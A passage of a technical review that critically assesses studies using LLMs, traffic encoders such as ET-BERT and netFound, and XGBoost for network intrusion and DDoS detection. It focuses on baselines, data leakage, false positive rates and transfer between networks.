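Guastalla and colleagues also used one afternoon of DDoS traffic from CICIDS2017. They cut its 85 features to four so that up to 70 labelled examples would fit in a prompt. GPT-3.5 approached 90% accuracy when given ten examples chosen for their similarity to the flow being classified. A fine-tuned version of Ada, an older OpenAI model, was the worst method with few examples but overtook the others at about 40 and reached 95% with 70. GPT-4 reached 92%, but they ran it only once because of its cost.

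The sensor data combined real activity from 4,060 urban devices with simulated attacks. After fine-tuning on 3,000 samples, Ada's F1 was about 0.96 when the attacking devices sent a lot of extra traffic, but below 0.7 at the lowest attack volume. The headline figures of 95% and 96% are both for fine-tuned models, and the 96% applies only to high-volume attacks.

These results are hard to interpret without a stronger baseline. On CICIDS2017, the researchers compared the LLMs with a small neural network trained on the same few flows, but not with decision trees. They also chose their prompt wording after several trials. If those trials used the test flows, the scores are somewhat too high.

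*DrLLM* (Yin, Liu and Xu, 2024) gives the model more context without any labelled examples. The first prompt contains the maximum, minimum, median, mean and variance of each feature across the data set. The LLM's reply and the flow then go into a second prompt, and the LLM estimates the probability of an attack. The full version also includes instructions to reason step by step and use a fixed output format. The table shows results on CIC-DDoS2019.

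| Model | F1, basic prompt | F1, full prompt | Recall, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat-v2 | 0.767 | 0.850 | 0.821 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.657 | 0.773 | 0.757 |
| Qwen2 57B | 0.653 | 0.744 | 0.756 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.512 | 0.590 | 0.442 |

The full prompt helped every model, but the best one still missed 18% of attacks. Based on its F1 and recall, about 12% of its alarms were false. Yin and colleagues don't say how many test flows were benign, so the false positive rate is unknown. They also compared the LLMs only with one another.

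The added statistics may not work the same way on a live network. CIC-DDoS2019 consists mostly of attack flows, so its medians presumably describe attacks. An operator's own statistics would mostly describe normal traffic, so a flow close to the median would suggest normal traffic rather than an attack.

### Mistral-7B on 5G traffic

*Are We Shooting Flies with Cannons?* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2026) gives a clearer comparison with conventional methods. It uses 5G-NIDD, a data set of 1.2 million labelled records from an experimental 5G network, about 61% of them malicious. The attacks include denial of service and port scans. The researchers kept 20 of the 92 features and trained XGBoost on about 875,000 records.

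They gave the same features to Mistral-7B, an open LLM from 2023, as name-value pairs and told it to answer only "Benign" or "Malicious". The few-shot prompt added one benign and one malicious example. Because the LLM was slow on their hardware, they tested it on 300 records, 118 benign and 182 malicious, chosen to keep the original proportions. They ran the test first on their own machine and then on a remote server through an API.

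| Method | Attacks caught | Benign records flagged | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, full test set | 99.96% | 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Mistral, local, zero-shot | 107 of 182 (59%) | 29 of 118 (25%) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Mistral, local, few-shot | 182 of 182 (100%) | 118 of 118 (100%) | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Mistral, API, zero-shot | 174 of 182 (96%) | 117 of 118 (99%) | 0.48 | 0.74 |
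| Mistral, API, few-shot | 129 of 182 (71%) | 87 of 118 (74%) | 0.49 | 0.65 |

The local zero-shot run was better than chance, but it missed two in five attacks and had a false positive rate of about 25%. With only 118 benign records, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 33%. The small sample does not explain the gap between the zero-shot run and XGBoost, which was nearly perfect on the same 300 records.

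Adding two examples to the prompt made the local model flag all 300 records. Its F1 score still rose from 0.67 to 0.75, because F1 does not count benign records correctly left unflagged. Choosing between the prompts by F1 alone would therefore favour the one with examples, even though a detector that flags every record is useless.

Through the API, the errors changed direction. Without examples the model flagged almost everything, and with examples it flagged less. Neither version was better than chance. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani write that the few-shot API version slightly outperformed the local one. It did flag fewer benign records, but its accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1 were all lower. (The paper gives this version a precision of 0.69, but the counts work out at 0.60, just below the local version's 0.61.)

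The paper doesn't explain the reversal. The local copy may have used compressed weights, or the two services may have formatted the prompt differently. The API requests without examples also averaged only 55 tokens, fewer than three for each feature's name and value. Those prompts may therefore have contained less than the paper's description suggests. An operator could not rely on a detector whose errors change this much when the same model moves to another server.

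The comparison favours XGBoost in one respect, because it had 875,000 labelled records and Mistral had at most two. An operator with that many labels has no reason to prompt Mistral-7B, but the study does not show what an operator without labels should use instead. Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani think it reasonable to assume that other general-purpose LLMs would face a similar trade-off between accuracy and cost, but one model from 2023 is weak evidence about the accuracy of others.

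### Changing the cut-off

A model that flags too many or too few flows might only need a different cut-off. In the DrLLM tests, Llama 3 caught 44% of attacks, but its AUC (the chance that a detector rates a random attack flow above a random benign one) was 0.81. The model therefore ranked flows fairly well, and a lower cut-off would have caught more attacks but also raised more false alarms.

In *From Flows to Words*, Rehman, Shah and colleagues (2025) adjusted the cut-off on UNSW-NB15, a data set of many kinds of intrusion. They also computed simple warning flags, such as an unusually high packet rate, and put them at the top of each prompt. Small models often gave every flow the same label without these flags. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 reached 78.5% accuracy on 200 flows when given them, but it still labelled 28 of 98 benign flows as attacks.

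On 2,000 flows, accuracy fell to 50%. The fall is too large to be chance, since the margin of error on 200 flows is about six percentage points. The prompts or the mix of flows probably differed between the two runs. Rehman and colleagues instead take the fall as a sign that prompting works poorly on larger test sets, but the model judges each flow separately, so the number of flows can't affect its answers.

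The researchers then used 300 flows to find the cut-off with the highest F1, a stated attack probability of about 0.15. On the other 1,700 flows, the model caught all 849 attacks but flagged 750 of 851 benign flows, a false positive rate of 88%. Its F1 was 0.69, compared with 0.67 for calling every flow an attack. When a detector is weak, choosing a cut-off by F1 therefore favours flagging everything. XGBoost reached 95% accuracy on the data set's official test portion.

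### Small models with a knowledge base

Some researchers want to run LLMs on local devices so that traffic data never leaves the network. These models have to be small, and describing each attack in the prompt is one way to help them. *Intelligent IoT Attack Detection Design via ODLLM with Feature Ranking-based Knowledge Base* (Verma, Wang and Bethel, 2025) tested this on the CIC IoT 2023 dataset with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

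They used a random forest to find the most informative features of each attack. A long knowledge base listed these features with their typical ranges, and a short one gave roughly a line per attack. For two of the models, the table shows the share of attack samples that each named correctly.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B, none | Llama, long | Llama, short | Gemma 2 9B, none | Gemma, long | Gemma, short |
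|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMP flood | 97.8% | 100% | 83.8% | 20.4% | 100% | 20.0% |
| UDP flood | 56.4% | 86.6% | 76.6% | 1.8% | 100% | 48.8% |
| TCP flood | 77.4% | 3.6% | 77.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PSH-ACK flood | 3.2% | 59.4% | 54.8% | 3.2% | 35.2% | 15.0% |

The long knowledge base raised Llama's score on UDP floods by 30 points but almost eliminated its ability to recognise TCP floods. Verma and colleagues think that too much detail overwhelms smaller models, and the short version did help their three-billion-parameter Llama on all four attacks. But the two versions also contradict each other. The gaps between packets in an ICMP flood are very high according to the long version and low according to the short one. TCP floods typically have no SYN flags in the long version, but elevated SYN flags in the short one.

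The study's sample prompt describes the packet rate as "High" and the SYN flag as "Elevated". A person or program has therefore already decided what counts as high on that network, which is a large part of detection. The study also reports no results for benign traffic, so it tests whether a model can name an attack when every sample is one, and it gives no false positive rate.

*Rethinking On-Device LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, added benign traffic. It tested models with only one to four billion parameters on 500 benign samples and 500 samples of each of five types of flood attack. With no help, the smallest Llama had an average F1 of 0.05.

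One prompt instructed the models to reason in three steps, checking packet size and rate, then the protocol number, then the TCP flags. These steps form a small decision tree that a few lines of code would apply without mistakes. With this prompt, Gemma 3 4B labelled no ICMP floods correctly, although the protocol number alone identifies ICMP.

Retrieving one to three similar labelled flows worked much better, with a best average F1 of 0.85. But when Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B were given several examples, more than 40% of the flows they labelled benign were attacks. The retrieval design includes an XGBoost classifier already trained to name the attacks, so the LLM is worth adding only if it improves on that classifier.

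### Labelled neighbours in the prompt

The detector in *Intelligent Detection and Mitigation of Carpet-Bombing DDoS Attacks in SDN* also relies on retrieval. Every ten seconds, the software records ten features of the traffic through each switch port, such as packets received and bytes sent per second, and writes them as text. A small embedding model, designed to give similar texts similar lists of numbers, turns the text into such a list. A similarity search then compares this list with those of 80,000 labelled records and returns the three closest benign and three closest attack records. The LLM receives all six with their labels, followed by the new record, and answers 0 for benign or 1 for attack.

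On 20,000 test records, Gemma 4 31B was 99.93% accurate with features written as sentences, with 13 false alarms and 2 missed attacks. With features in JSON, a structured text format, it was 99.94% accurate, with 7 false alarms and 6 missed attacks. (The paper's text swaps true positives and true negatives, but the totals for each class make the intended meaning clear.)

The JSON version's false positive rate is about 0.06%. Since the system checks each port 8,640 times a day, that rate would produce five or six false alarms per port per day. Each one blocks the port until it has been inactive for 40 seconds.

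The study does not test any method without an LLM, so it does not show whether the retrieved records alone would do as well. A majority vote among them would always tie, because the system retrieves three records of each kind. But the software already measures how close each record is, so it could copy the label of the closest one.

Judging by the sample prompt, a simpler method might work very well. The three benign examples have 3,837 to 7,090 received packets, averaging about 1,430 bytes each. The three attack examples have 209,303 to 334,864, averaging about 167 bytes. The new record has 4,386 packets averaging 1,440 bytes, so a threshold on the packet count would be enough to classify it as benign, without embeddings or a language model.

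An LLM can make worse use of similar labelled flows than a majority vote would. In 2023, Guastalla and colleagues retrieved such flows for GPT-4 and examined some of its mistakes. GPT-4's output stated that similar examples appeared under both labels, and it chose between the labels arbitrarily, although a count of the identical examples would have favoured one label.

The choice of LLM made some difference in the carpet-bombing study. With features written as sentences, GPT-4o-mini made about 288 errors and Gemma 4 made 15. If all the models received the same neighbours as examples, as the design implies, Gemma used them better than GPT-4o-mini did, but it might still do no better than copying the label of the closest neighbour.

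It is also unclear whether text is a good format for finding similar traffic samples. Pan and colleagues found that an ordinary text-embedding model did not clearly separate similar kinds of TCP flood, so they searched on the numerical features instead.

The simulated network also lacks the main difficulty of carpet bombing. It has thirty hosts, four of which attack two servers each, and even the weakest attack sends about 20,000 packets per second. The detector watches the ports where the attackers' traffic enters the network, before it spreads out. An internet provider under attack usually sees the traffic at the receiving end, where it arrives from many outside networks and each target address receives only a little.

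### Tested models and current models

None of these labelling tests used a 2026 frontier model, though other researchers may have tested one. The carpet-bombing study used the newest models, which were Grok-4.1-fast, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash, all from 2025, and the more recent but fairly small Gemma 4. The study gave them all retrieved examples, so it didn't measure how they would perform without any.

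Even very recent papers test old models. *Do LLMs Understand Network Traces?* (Gosálvez-White, Magán-Carrión and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, tested Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024. The test consisted of 19 factual questions about records of benign packets, such as which ports appeared most often, and did not cover attack detection. The best model, Qwen 2.5 72B, gave fully correct answers 60% of the time when the records took up half of the available input, and 39% when they filled it, which took only a few hundred packets.

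Models of every size had difficulty counting packets. This is a serious weakness in a DDoS detector, because a flood often differs from normal traffic mainly in how many packets it contains. Ordinary software counts packets exactly, so it makes sense to do the counting there before passing anything to the LLM.

A frontier model might count more reliably, follow the three-step rules without mistakes and depend less on the exact wording of a prompt. Tests on models with a few billion parameters can't rule this out, and Mistral-7B's false positive rate of 25% can't be used to estimate the rate for a model several generations newer. A newer model could also write and run a program to analyse the traffic. *NetAgent* (2026) takes this approach, prompting an LLM to plan the analysis and compare several classifiers. A high score for such a system would be partly due to the classifiers.

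Even a better model would lack the information it needs if the prompt described one flow and left out the rest of the network's traffic. Newer models are also more likely to have been pre-trained on text about CICIDS2017 and similar data sets, including which ports and packet sizes the attacks used. A high zero-shot score on those data sets could therefore come partly from memorisation, so a fair test would need traffic recorded after the model's training ended.

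## Audits of transformers pre-trained on raw traffic

Unlike the LLMs in the previous two sections, traffic encoders such as ET-BERT are pre-trained on the bytes of captured packets. Researchers mostly test them on identifying the application or website behind an encrypted connection, and only a few of the results below involve attacks of any kind. A model's ability to distinguish 120 websites is weak evidence that it could recognise a flood. The encoders also usually process only the first few packets of a single flow, so they would miss patterns visible only across many flows, as in carpet bombing.

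The mistakes auditors found in these tests are more relevant to DDoS detection, because they could happen with any labelled traffic. How much a model can learn from encrypted bytes also matters, since many HTTP floods arrive over encrypted connections.

### How the encoders learn from bytes

*ET-BERT* (Lin, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) adapted BERT's training method to packets. It splits a packet's bytes into overlapping pairs and treats each pair as a token. For example, a message in TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, might open with the bytes 16 03 03 00 7a, which become the tokens 1603, 0303, 0300 and 007a. There are 65,536 possible pairs, and the model takes in up to 512 tokens at a time.

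During pre-training, the software picks 15% of the tokens at random and hides most of them behind a mask. ET-BERT has to predict the originals from the tokens around them, and its loss is

L = −Σ log P(*tokenᵢ* | *X̄*)

where the sum covers the chosen positions and *X̄* is the sequence with the masks in place. In a second exercise, the model decides whether two groups of packets belong together. Lin and colleagues pre-trained it on about 30 gigabytes of unlabelled traffic and then fine-tuned it on labelled examples. They reported an F1 of 97.4% on CSTNET-TLS 1.3, a data set of visits to 120 websites.

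Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Self-Supervised Representation Learning for Encrypted Traffic* that the overlapping pairs make the masking exercise too easy. If the mask covers 0303 in the example, the token before it still ends in 03 and the token after it begins with 03, so both missing bytes remain visible. With 15% of tokens chosen at random, both neighbours of a chosen token are untouched about 72% of the time. The model can therefore often copy the missing bytes without learning how the bytes in a packet depend on one another.

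YaTC treats a flow as an image. It takes 80 header bytes and 240 payload bytes from each of the first five packets, arranges them in a grid, and learns to reconstruct hidden patches of the grid. Its loss is the squared difference between the predicted and true byte values, which suits pixel brightness better than codes in a packet header. In the header's protocol field, for example, 6 means TCP and 17 means UDP. If both are equally likely, the guess with the lowest expected loss is 11.5, which doesn't correspond to any protocol.

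Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *netFound*, give each header field its own token and leave out payloads and IP addresses. They add the time between packets, packet direction, and the size of each burst, a run of packets close together in a flow. The model applies self-attention within each burst, then across summaries of the bursts. They pre-trained the current version on traffic from a US university, drawing on a collection of four billion flows.

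### Two ways to leak the answers

Leakage often begins when researchers divide their data into training and test portions. TCP numbers the bytes in each connection, starting from a random value, so packets in the same flow have similar sequence numbers. Suppose a data set contains one visit to each of two websites, and a researcher divides the packets at random:

| Packet | Website | Sequence number | Portion |
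|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2,104,000,000 | Training |
| 2 | A | 2,104,001,400 | Test |
| 3 | B | 771,000,000 | Training |
| 4 | B | 771,001,400 | Test |

A model can label both test packets correctly by learning that numbers near 2.1 billion mean website A, but this rule is useless for the next visit to A, which will start from a different random number. A random split makes this kind of leakage almost unavoidable. If 80% of packets go into training, a test packet from a ten-packet flow has only about a one in two million chance of having no packet from its own flow in the training set.

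Addresses and ports can reveal a flow's class even when all its packets stay together in the training or test set, for example if all the attack traffic comes from one laboratory machine. Other header fields, such as time-to-live, can reveal the class in a similar way.

Keeping flows whole may not be strict enough for DDoS data. In a SYN flood with forged sources, almost every packet has a new source address and so counts as a new flow. A per-flow split would then put near-identical traffic from one attack tool in both portions, which is the same flaw as in DoLLM's split. Keeping each attack entirely in one portion would be safer.

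### How far accuracy fell without the leaks

Zhao, Dettori and colleagues (2025), in *The Sweet Danger of Sugar*, report that all earlier studies that classified single packets had split their data into training and test sets packet by packet. They retested five published encoders and added their own, Pcap-Encoder. It starts from T5, a language model pre-trained on text, and learns to answer questions about packet headers, such as what the destination address is.

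The table shows accuracy at identifying the website from one packet in CSTNET-TLS 1.3, where random guessing would score 0.8%. The frozen scores show what each encoder learned from pre-training alone.

| Model | Random packet split, fine-tuned | Whole flows, fine-tuned | Whole flows, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| ET-BERT | 97.4% | 28.0% | 10.9% |
| YaTC | 98.2% | 36.6% | 15.5% |
| NetMamba | 97.4% | 40.7% | 8.8% |
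| TrafficFormer | 86.0% | 43.7% | 29.7% |
| netFound | 71.0% | 39.9% | 1.9% |
| Pcap-Encoder | 88.6% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Leakage may not explain the whole drop between the first two columns, because Zhao and colleagues also cut every website's training data to the size of the smallest for the whole-flow test, while the random split kept ET-BERT's original proportions. In a second experiment, which isolates the leak better, they kept the random split but replaced the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test packets with random values. ET-BERT's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 19.5%. When they removed these fields from the training packets as well, accuracy was 52.2%, so at least 45 percentage points of the original accuracy had depended on them.

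Zhao and colleagues also trained ET-BERT from random weights on the leaky split, where a model needs only to match sequence numbers. It reached 97.1%, almost the same as with pre-training, and they conclude that its pre-training is mostly useless. The result shows that pre-training isn't needed to exploit the leak, but a fair test of pre-training would have repeated the comparison with whole flows, where it had much more room to help.

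The single-packet tests also put models built to read flows at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues imitated a flow by repeating one packet, five times for YaTC and NetMamba and 72 times for netFound. With real flows and no packet leakage, fine-tuned netFound identified the website with 90.8% accuracy, NetMamba with 78.3% and YaTC with 77.3%. With frozen encoders, the same models reached only 28.0%, 16.9% and 34.0%, respectively. The audit is therefore strong evidence against the published packet scores and against the value of what these encoders had learnt in pre-training, but much weaker evidence that the architectures cannot classify traffic after fine-tuning.

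Decision trees also relied on identifiers. Given hand-picked header fields, XGBoost reached a Macro-F1 (the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class) of 82.0% on single packets, compared with 69.2% for fine-tuned Pcap-Encoder. Without IP addresses, XGBoost's score halved to 41.3%, and frozen Pcap-Encoder's fell from 63.7% to 13.0%. A website's IP address can be a legitimate clue while the site stays on the same server. IP addresses are less useful for detecting DDoS attacks, because the source may be forged and the botnet changes from one attack to the next.

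Liu and colleagues found the same dependence when they classified whole flows from CSTNET. Hiding addresses, ports and protocol lowered fine-tuned ET-BERT's Macro-F1 from 85.23% to 60.04%, and YaTC's from 92.92% to 74.42%. With these fields hidden, frozen ET-BERT reached only 17.89% accuracy, close to the 20.5% that Zhao and colleagues measured on flows.

Such shortcuts also affect attack data. Beltiukov and colleagues examined Heartbleed, an attack that steals data from a server's memory, in the CIC-IDS-2017 data set. ET-BERT, YaTC and Pcap-Encoder all detected it with an F1 above 0.999. When the researchers removed a known shortcut by splitting the long recorded flow into separate attacks, all three scored 0.01 or less. The researchers' own model, netFound, stayed above 0.999.

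### What there is to learn in encrypted bytes

Filling in masked bytes teaches a model something only if the visible bytes carry information about the hidden ones. Liu and colleagues measured this with mutual information. For bytes *k* positions apart, it is

I*ₖ* = Σ P*ₖ*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [P*ₖ*(*x*, *y*) / (P*ₖ*(*x*) P*ₖ*(*y*))]

where P*ₖ*(*x*, *y*) is the share of such pairs with values *x* and *y*, P*ₖ*(*x*) and P*ₖ*(*y*) are the shares for each value separately, and the sum covers all possible pairs. If the two bytes are independent, the fraction equals 1, its logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0 bits. If the first byte always determines the second and all 256 values are equally common, it is 8 bits.

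In ciphertext, the encrypted part of a packet, mutual information between bytes was close to zero at every distance measured. It was substantially higher in the parts that TLS leaves readable, especially between adjacent bytes. The measure covers only pairs, so it could miss a pattern involving three or more bytes, but good encryption should not leave one. Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* that a model can learn only the length of ciphertext in TLS 1.3, the current version. Lin and colleagues had argued that encrypted traffic is not perfectly random and so contains implicit patterns.

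Older data sets made that argument look stronger than it was. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that most classifiers proposed for encrypted traffic had been tested on largely unencrypted data. *ProtoTab* (Huang, Li and Yang, 2026) reports that the group classed as unencrypted 98.9% of sessions in ISCXVPN2016 and 94.7% in USTC-TFC2016, two popular data sets.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the most useful payload bytes are in the first packet. Their best model identified CSTNET websites with 90.35% accuracy. Shuffling the payload bytes of packets two to five reduced accuracy only slightly, to 89.04%. Shuffling only the first packet's payload reduced it to 61.14%, about as low as replacing every payload with random bytes (60.63%). The first packet can contain the server's opening handshake message, part of which is unencrypted, while the later packets contain mostly ciphertext.

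The value of payloads for DDoS detection therefore depends on the attack. A DNS amplification attack usually delivers readable DNS replies, while a SYN packet normally has no payload. In an HTTP flood over TLS, a detector outside the server has to rely on packet lengths, timing, headers and the readable parts of the handshake. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) similarly found that bytes were most informative for weakly encrypted malware, and packet sequences for strongly encrypted web traffic.

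### Better pre-training

Liu and colleagues built ByteBERT, which has the same architecture and training schedule as ET-BERT but uses single bytes as tokens, so the neighbours of a masked byte no longer contain a copy of it. On CSTNET flows, Macro-F1 rose from 11.5% to 48.9% with a frozen encoder and from 60.0% to 86.2% after fine-tuning. Because so little else changed, this is good evidence that ET-BERT's poor results came largely from its overlapping tokens.

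They then built a second encoder, TrafficDCNet, which predicts the next byte and learns how to group bytes. AlignTraffic combines the two encoders. During pre-training, both process the same traffic sample, and the model learns to give matching samples similar embeddings and different samples dissimilar ones, while still predicting masked bytes. Removing the two matching tasks lowered Macro-F1 on CSTNET by 17 points with the pre-trained model frozen.

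The table below compares Macro-F1 scores with identifiers hidden and flows kept whole. The tree-based column gives the best score among random forest, XGBoost and LightGBM, a method similar to XGBoost. ISCX-Direct contains application traffic sent directly, and ISCX-VPN contains application traffic sent through a VPN. Liu and colleagues had removed the unencrypted flows from both.

| Task | Tree-based | AlignTraffic, frozen | AlignTraffic, fine-tuned |
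|---|---|---|---|
| CSTNET, flows | 58.5% | 64.2% | 89.2% |
| ISCX-Direct, flows | 69.1% | 65.0% | 83.9% |
| ISCX-Direct, packets | 68.4% | 64.9% | 74.3% |
| ISCX-VPN, packets | 59.4% | 74.3% | 83.4% |
| CSTNET, packets | 63.7% | not reported | 25.0% |
| Tor, packets | 3.2% | 23.8% | 25.8% |

In the first four rows, fine-tuned AlignTraffic beats the trees by 6 to 31 percentage points. This seriously challenges the audit by Zhao and colleagues, which found that trees matched or beat pre-trained encoders on single packets. The leakage controls are similar to theirs, and the gains are too large to be noise. AlignTraffic also beat a classifier already in commercial use when both were trained on traffic from one region of China and tested on traffic from two cities elsewhere, by 0.7 points in Beijing and 4.7 in Xi'an.

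AlignTraffic's lead over the trees depends partly on the measure. On CSTNET flows, it was 12 points in accuracy (90.4% against 78.1%) but 31 points in Macro-F1. The trees were evidently poor at rare classes, and balancing their training data might have helped. Liu and colleagues used mostly default settings for the trees. They also don't report how AlignTraffic performs when trained from random weights, so the contribution of pre-training as a whole is unknown.

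The last two rows show where the approach fails. A single CSTNET packet is often nearly all ciphertext, and trees with explicit protocol features did far better on these packets. Every method failed on Tor, which adds further layers of encryption, though that test had only 68 flows.

Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation for the weakness of byte models. Their model, ProtoTab, receives each flow as a table, with packets as rows and header fields as columns. On CipherSpectrum, a data set of 41 websites using TLS 1.3, ProtoTab's Macro-F1 was 89.3%, compared with 71.2% for XGBoost and 62.6% for the best byte model. All the models received the same information, with payloads and identifying fields removed. Without pre-training, ProtoTab kept most of its lead over the byte models. A transformer can therefore outperform decision trees on encrypted traffic without relying on leakage,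 but the format of its input may matter more than pre-training.

The current version of netFound is the strongest evidence that a frozen encoder can be useful. Some of its creators had earlier examined four encoders in *Demystifying Network Foundation Models* (2025) and found that the models gave very different flows nearly identical embeddings. They designed netFound around those findings, which may explain why it does well on their own measures. One measure tests whether a simple classifier can use the embeddings to identify the network conditions a flow met, such as competing traffic, when the payload is the same. NetFound's F1 was 0.95 and the best rival's was 0.62. Timing information of this kind could help detect encrypted floods, but the test included no attacks.

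With its weights frozen, the largest version of netFound had an F1 of 0.81 on ISCX-VPN, compared with 0.67 for the next best model. Its lead was much smaller on CIC-IDS-2017, the only intrusion data set in the comparison, at 0.994 to 0.992. These scores weight each class by its size, so they could hide poor results on rare attacks. Beltiukov and colleagues did not include decision trees in the comparison. After fine-tuning, Pcap-Encoder did better than netFound on a task with 210 mobile apps. Its top ten predictions included the right app 87% of the time, compared with 65% for netFound. This result, from the paper's own table, contradicts its description of the fine-tuned netFound as the top performer on every benchmark.

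These frozen results differ widely from the 28.0% that Zhao and colleagues measured. Zhao and colleagues used different data and apparently an earlier version of netFound, since they list one pre-training task and the current version has four. Nobody has yet run the current netFound and AlignTraffic on the same flows to settle the matter.

### When the encryption changes

A test that avoids both kinds of leakage can still give too high a score if the traffic later changes. *SEROA* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports that encoders' strong results on randomly divided data did not carry over to traffic recorded after their training data.

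Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *The Colossus with Feet of Clay*, isolated one cause of such change. Browsers and websites are adopting a new way to agree on encryption keys that should also resist attacks by future quantum computers. It adds a second key exchange to the usual one, so the browser sends 1,216 bytes of key data instead of 32, and the server sends 1,120 instead of 32. The handshake may then need more packets, which shifts later bytes from their usual positions.

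The researchers visited 195 websites 120 times with each method, using the same browser and network. The table shows how accurately two encoders identified the site.

| Training traffic | Test traffic | ET-BERT | YaTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old key exchange | Old | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| Old key exchange | New | 62.6% | 35.8% |
| New key exchange | New | 93.3% | 99.9% |
| New key exchange | Old | 60.4% | 97.1% |

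Training on the new traffic restored accuracy, so the websites were still recognisable, but models trained on the old traffic had learnt patterns that no longer identified them reliably. Pre-training did not prevent this. A convolutional network without pre-training started much lower, at 58.6%, and fell to 37.3%.

YaTC's figures warrant some caution. The weighted average of its results on old and new traffic suggests it should score about 49% on a test set with 80% new traffic, but its reported score is 72.5%. ET-BERT's result looks more reliable because its accuracy fell steadily as the share of new traffic rose.

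Of the 2,060 popular websites that Li, Meng and colleagues checked, 50.3% already used the new method. It could affect the detection of HTTP floods, but not of SYN floods or DNS amplification, which involve no TLS handshake. If bots run older software than ordinary browsers, an encoder could learn to recognise them by their smaller key exchange, but that would stop working once the bots' software was updated.

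## Tests on a second network and against disguised traffic

Researchers trained and tested most of the detectors described so far on traffic from the same source, and Mehavilla and colleagues left tests on other data sets to later work. An operator's traffic comes from a different network, changes from month to month, and may include floods that an attacker has altered to look normal. Detectors often do far worse under these conditions, and neither language models nor decision trees consistently do better than the other.

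### From one network to another

In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They fine-tuned RoBERTa with LoRA on text listing the name and value of each flow's features, and gave XGBoost the same values as numbers. The flows came from UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (UNSW and CIC below), which two institutes recorded on separate test networks. Both data sets have versions with the same NetFlow features, so a model trained on one can process the other. Atif and Ali drew 50,000 benign and 50,000 attack flows from each.

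XGBoost and RoBERTa scored almost the same when trained and tested on the same network. XGBoost's F1 was 0.997 on UNSW and 0.978 on CIC, and RoBERTa's was 0.994 and 0.975. The next table shows the results for models trained on UNSW and tested on CIC.

| | XGBoost | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.812 | 0.658 |
| Attacks caught | 87.1% | 87.1% |
| Benign flows flagged | 27.5% | 77.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.798 | 0.548 |

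RoBERTa's balanced accuracy was 0.55, which is close to chance. This describes the result better than its F1 of 0.66, because a program that flags every flow would have an F1 of 0.67 on a test set that is half attacks.

XGBoost's false positive rate would also make it unusable on a live network. About 12% of flows in the full CIC data set are attacks. If the error rates stayed the same on that data, about 30% of XGBoost's alarms and about 13% of RoBERTa's would be correct, compared with 12% for flows picked at random.

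In the reverse test, with training on CIC and testing on UNSW, both models performed at about chance level, with balanced accuracies of 0.505 and 0.504. This time they flagged almost no traffic. XGBoost caught 3.9% of attacks and, judging by its balanced accuracy, flagged about 2.9% of benign flows.

Atif and Ali suggest that the models learned to associate attacks with high volume because CIC's attacks are mostly floods and password guessing. Most UNSW attacks, such as probes and exploits, produce less traffic. If they are right, few of the missed attacks were floods, so the reverse result is not very relevant to DDoS detection. But the researchers did not record which types of attack each model detected. This also means that XGBoost's better result on CIC doesn't show how many DDoS flows it detected.

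The gap between XGBoost and RoBERTa is also uncertain because Atif and Ali trained RoBERTa only once. They trained a random forest four times, and its F1 on CIC ranged from 0.57 to 0.76, a spread wider than that gap. XGBoost's four runs gave identical results, but nothing that affected the outcome changed between them, so they count as one run.

### Time-to-live and other shortcuts

Every packet carries a time-to-live (TTL) value. Linux and macOS usually set it to 64 and Windows to 128, and each router along the way lowers it by one. In UNSW, different machines produced the benign and the attack traffic. If packets from the attacking machines arrived with a TTL of 62, say, and all others with 126, a single threshold would separate them perfectly but could be useless on another network.

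To find shortcuts like this, Atif and Ali measured how well each feature predicted the label by itself. They then removed the suspicious features in three steps, retraining XGBoost on UNSW each time and testing it on both networks.

| Removed so far | Features left | F1 on UNSW | F1 on CIC | CIC attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTL | 36 | 0.997 | 0.049 | 96.6% |
| TTL, packet lengths | 32 | 0.997 | 0.028 | 98.5% |
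| TTL, packet lengths, TCP windows, server's TCP flags | 29 | 0.997 | 0.812 | 12.9% |

The scores on UNSW hardly changed, so a test on one network would not have revealed the problem. Atif and Ali conclude that the misleading information is spread over many features, and that the packet lengths also contained some information useful on both networks.

The last two rows differ in only three features, the server's TCP flags and the largest TCP window in each direction. A TCP window is the amount of data a machine is ready to receive, which depends heavily on its operating system. A simpler explanation may be that these three features misled XGBoost on CIC, which would be easy to check by removing only them.

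The choice of features also favoured XGBoost. Atif and Ali compared the two models on CIC using the third feature set, which they had chosen because it gave XGBoost its best result on CIC. They did not repeat the search for RoBERTa. An operator would need labelled attacks from a new network to choose features this way, and with either of the other sets XGBoost would have missed more than 96% of attacks. XGBoost's F1 of 0.81 is therefore closer to a best case than to what an operator should expect. The study's evidence for XGBoost is still stronger than its evidence for RoBERTa, which has no good transfer result.

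Cantone and colleagues, whom Atif and Ali cite, found that four other classifiers also transferred poorly, with the same drop from near-perfect scores, in tests on four data sets.

### Later traffic and new attacks

A detector's own network also changes over time. In *A Systematic Comparison of Large Language Models Performance for Intrusion Detection*, Bui, Boffa and colleagues (2024) studied about two million events that a commercial firewall had flagged between late May and early October 2023. The models received the packet contents as text, together with addresses, ports and protocol, and had to sort each event into one of five classes, ranging from successful attacks to false alarms.

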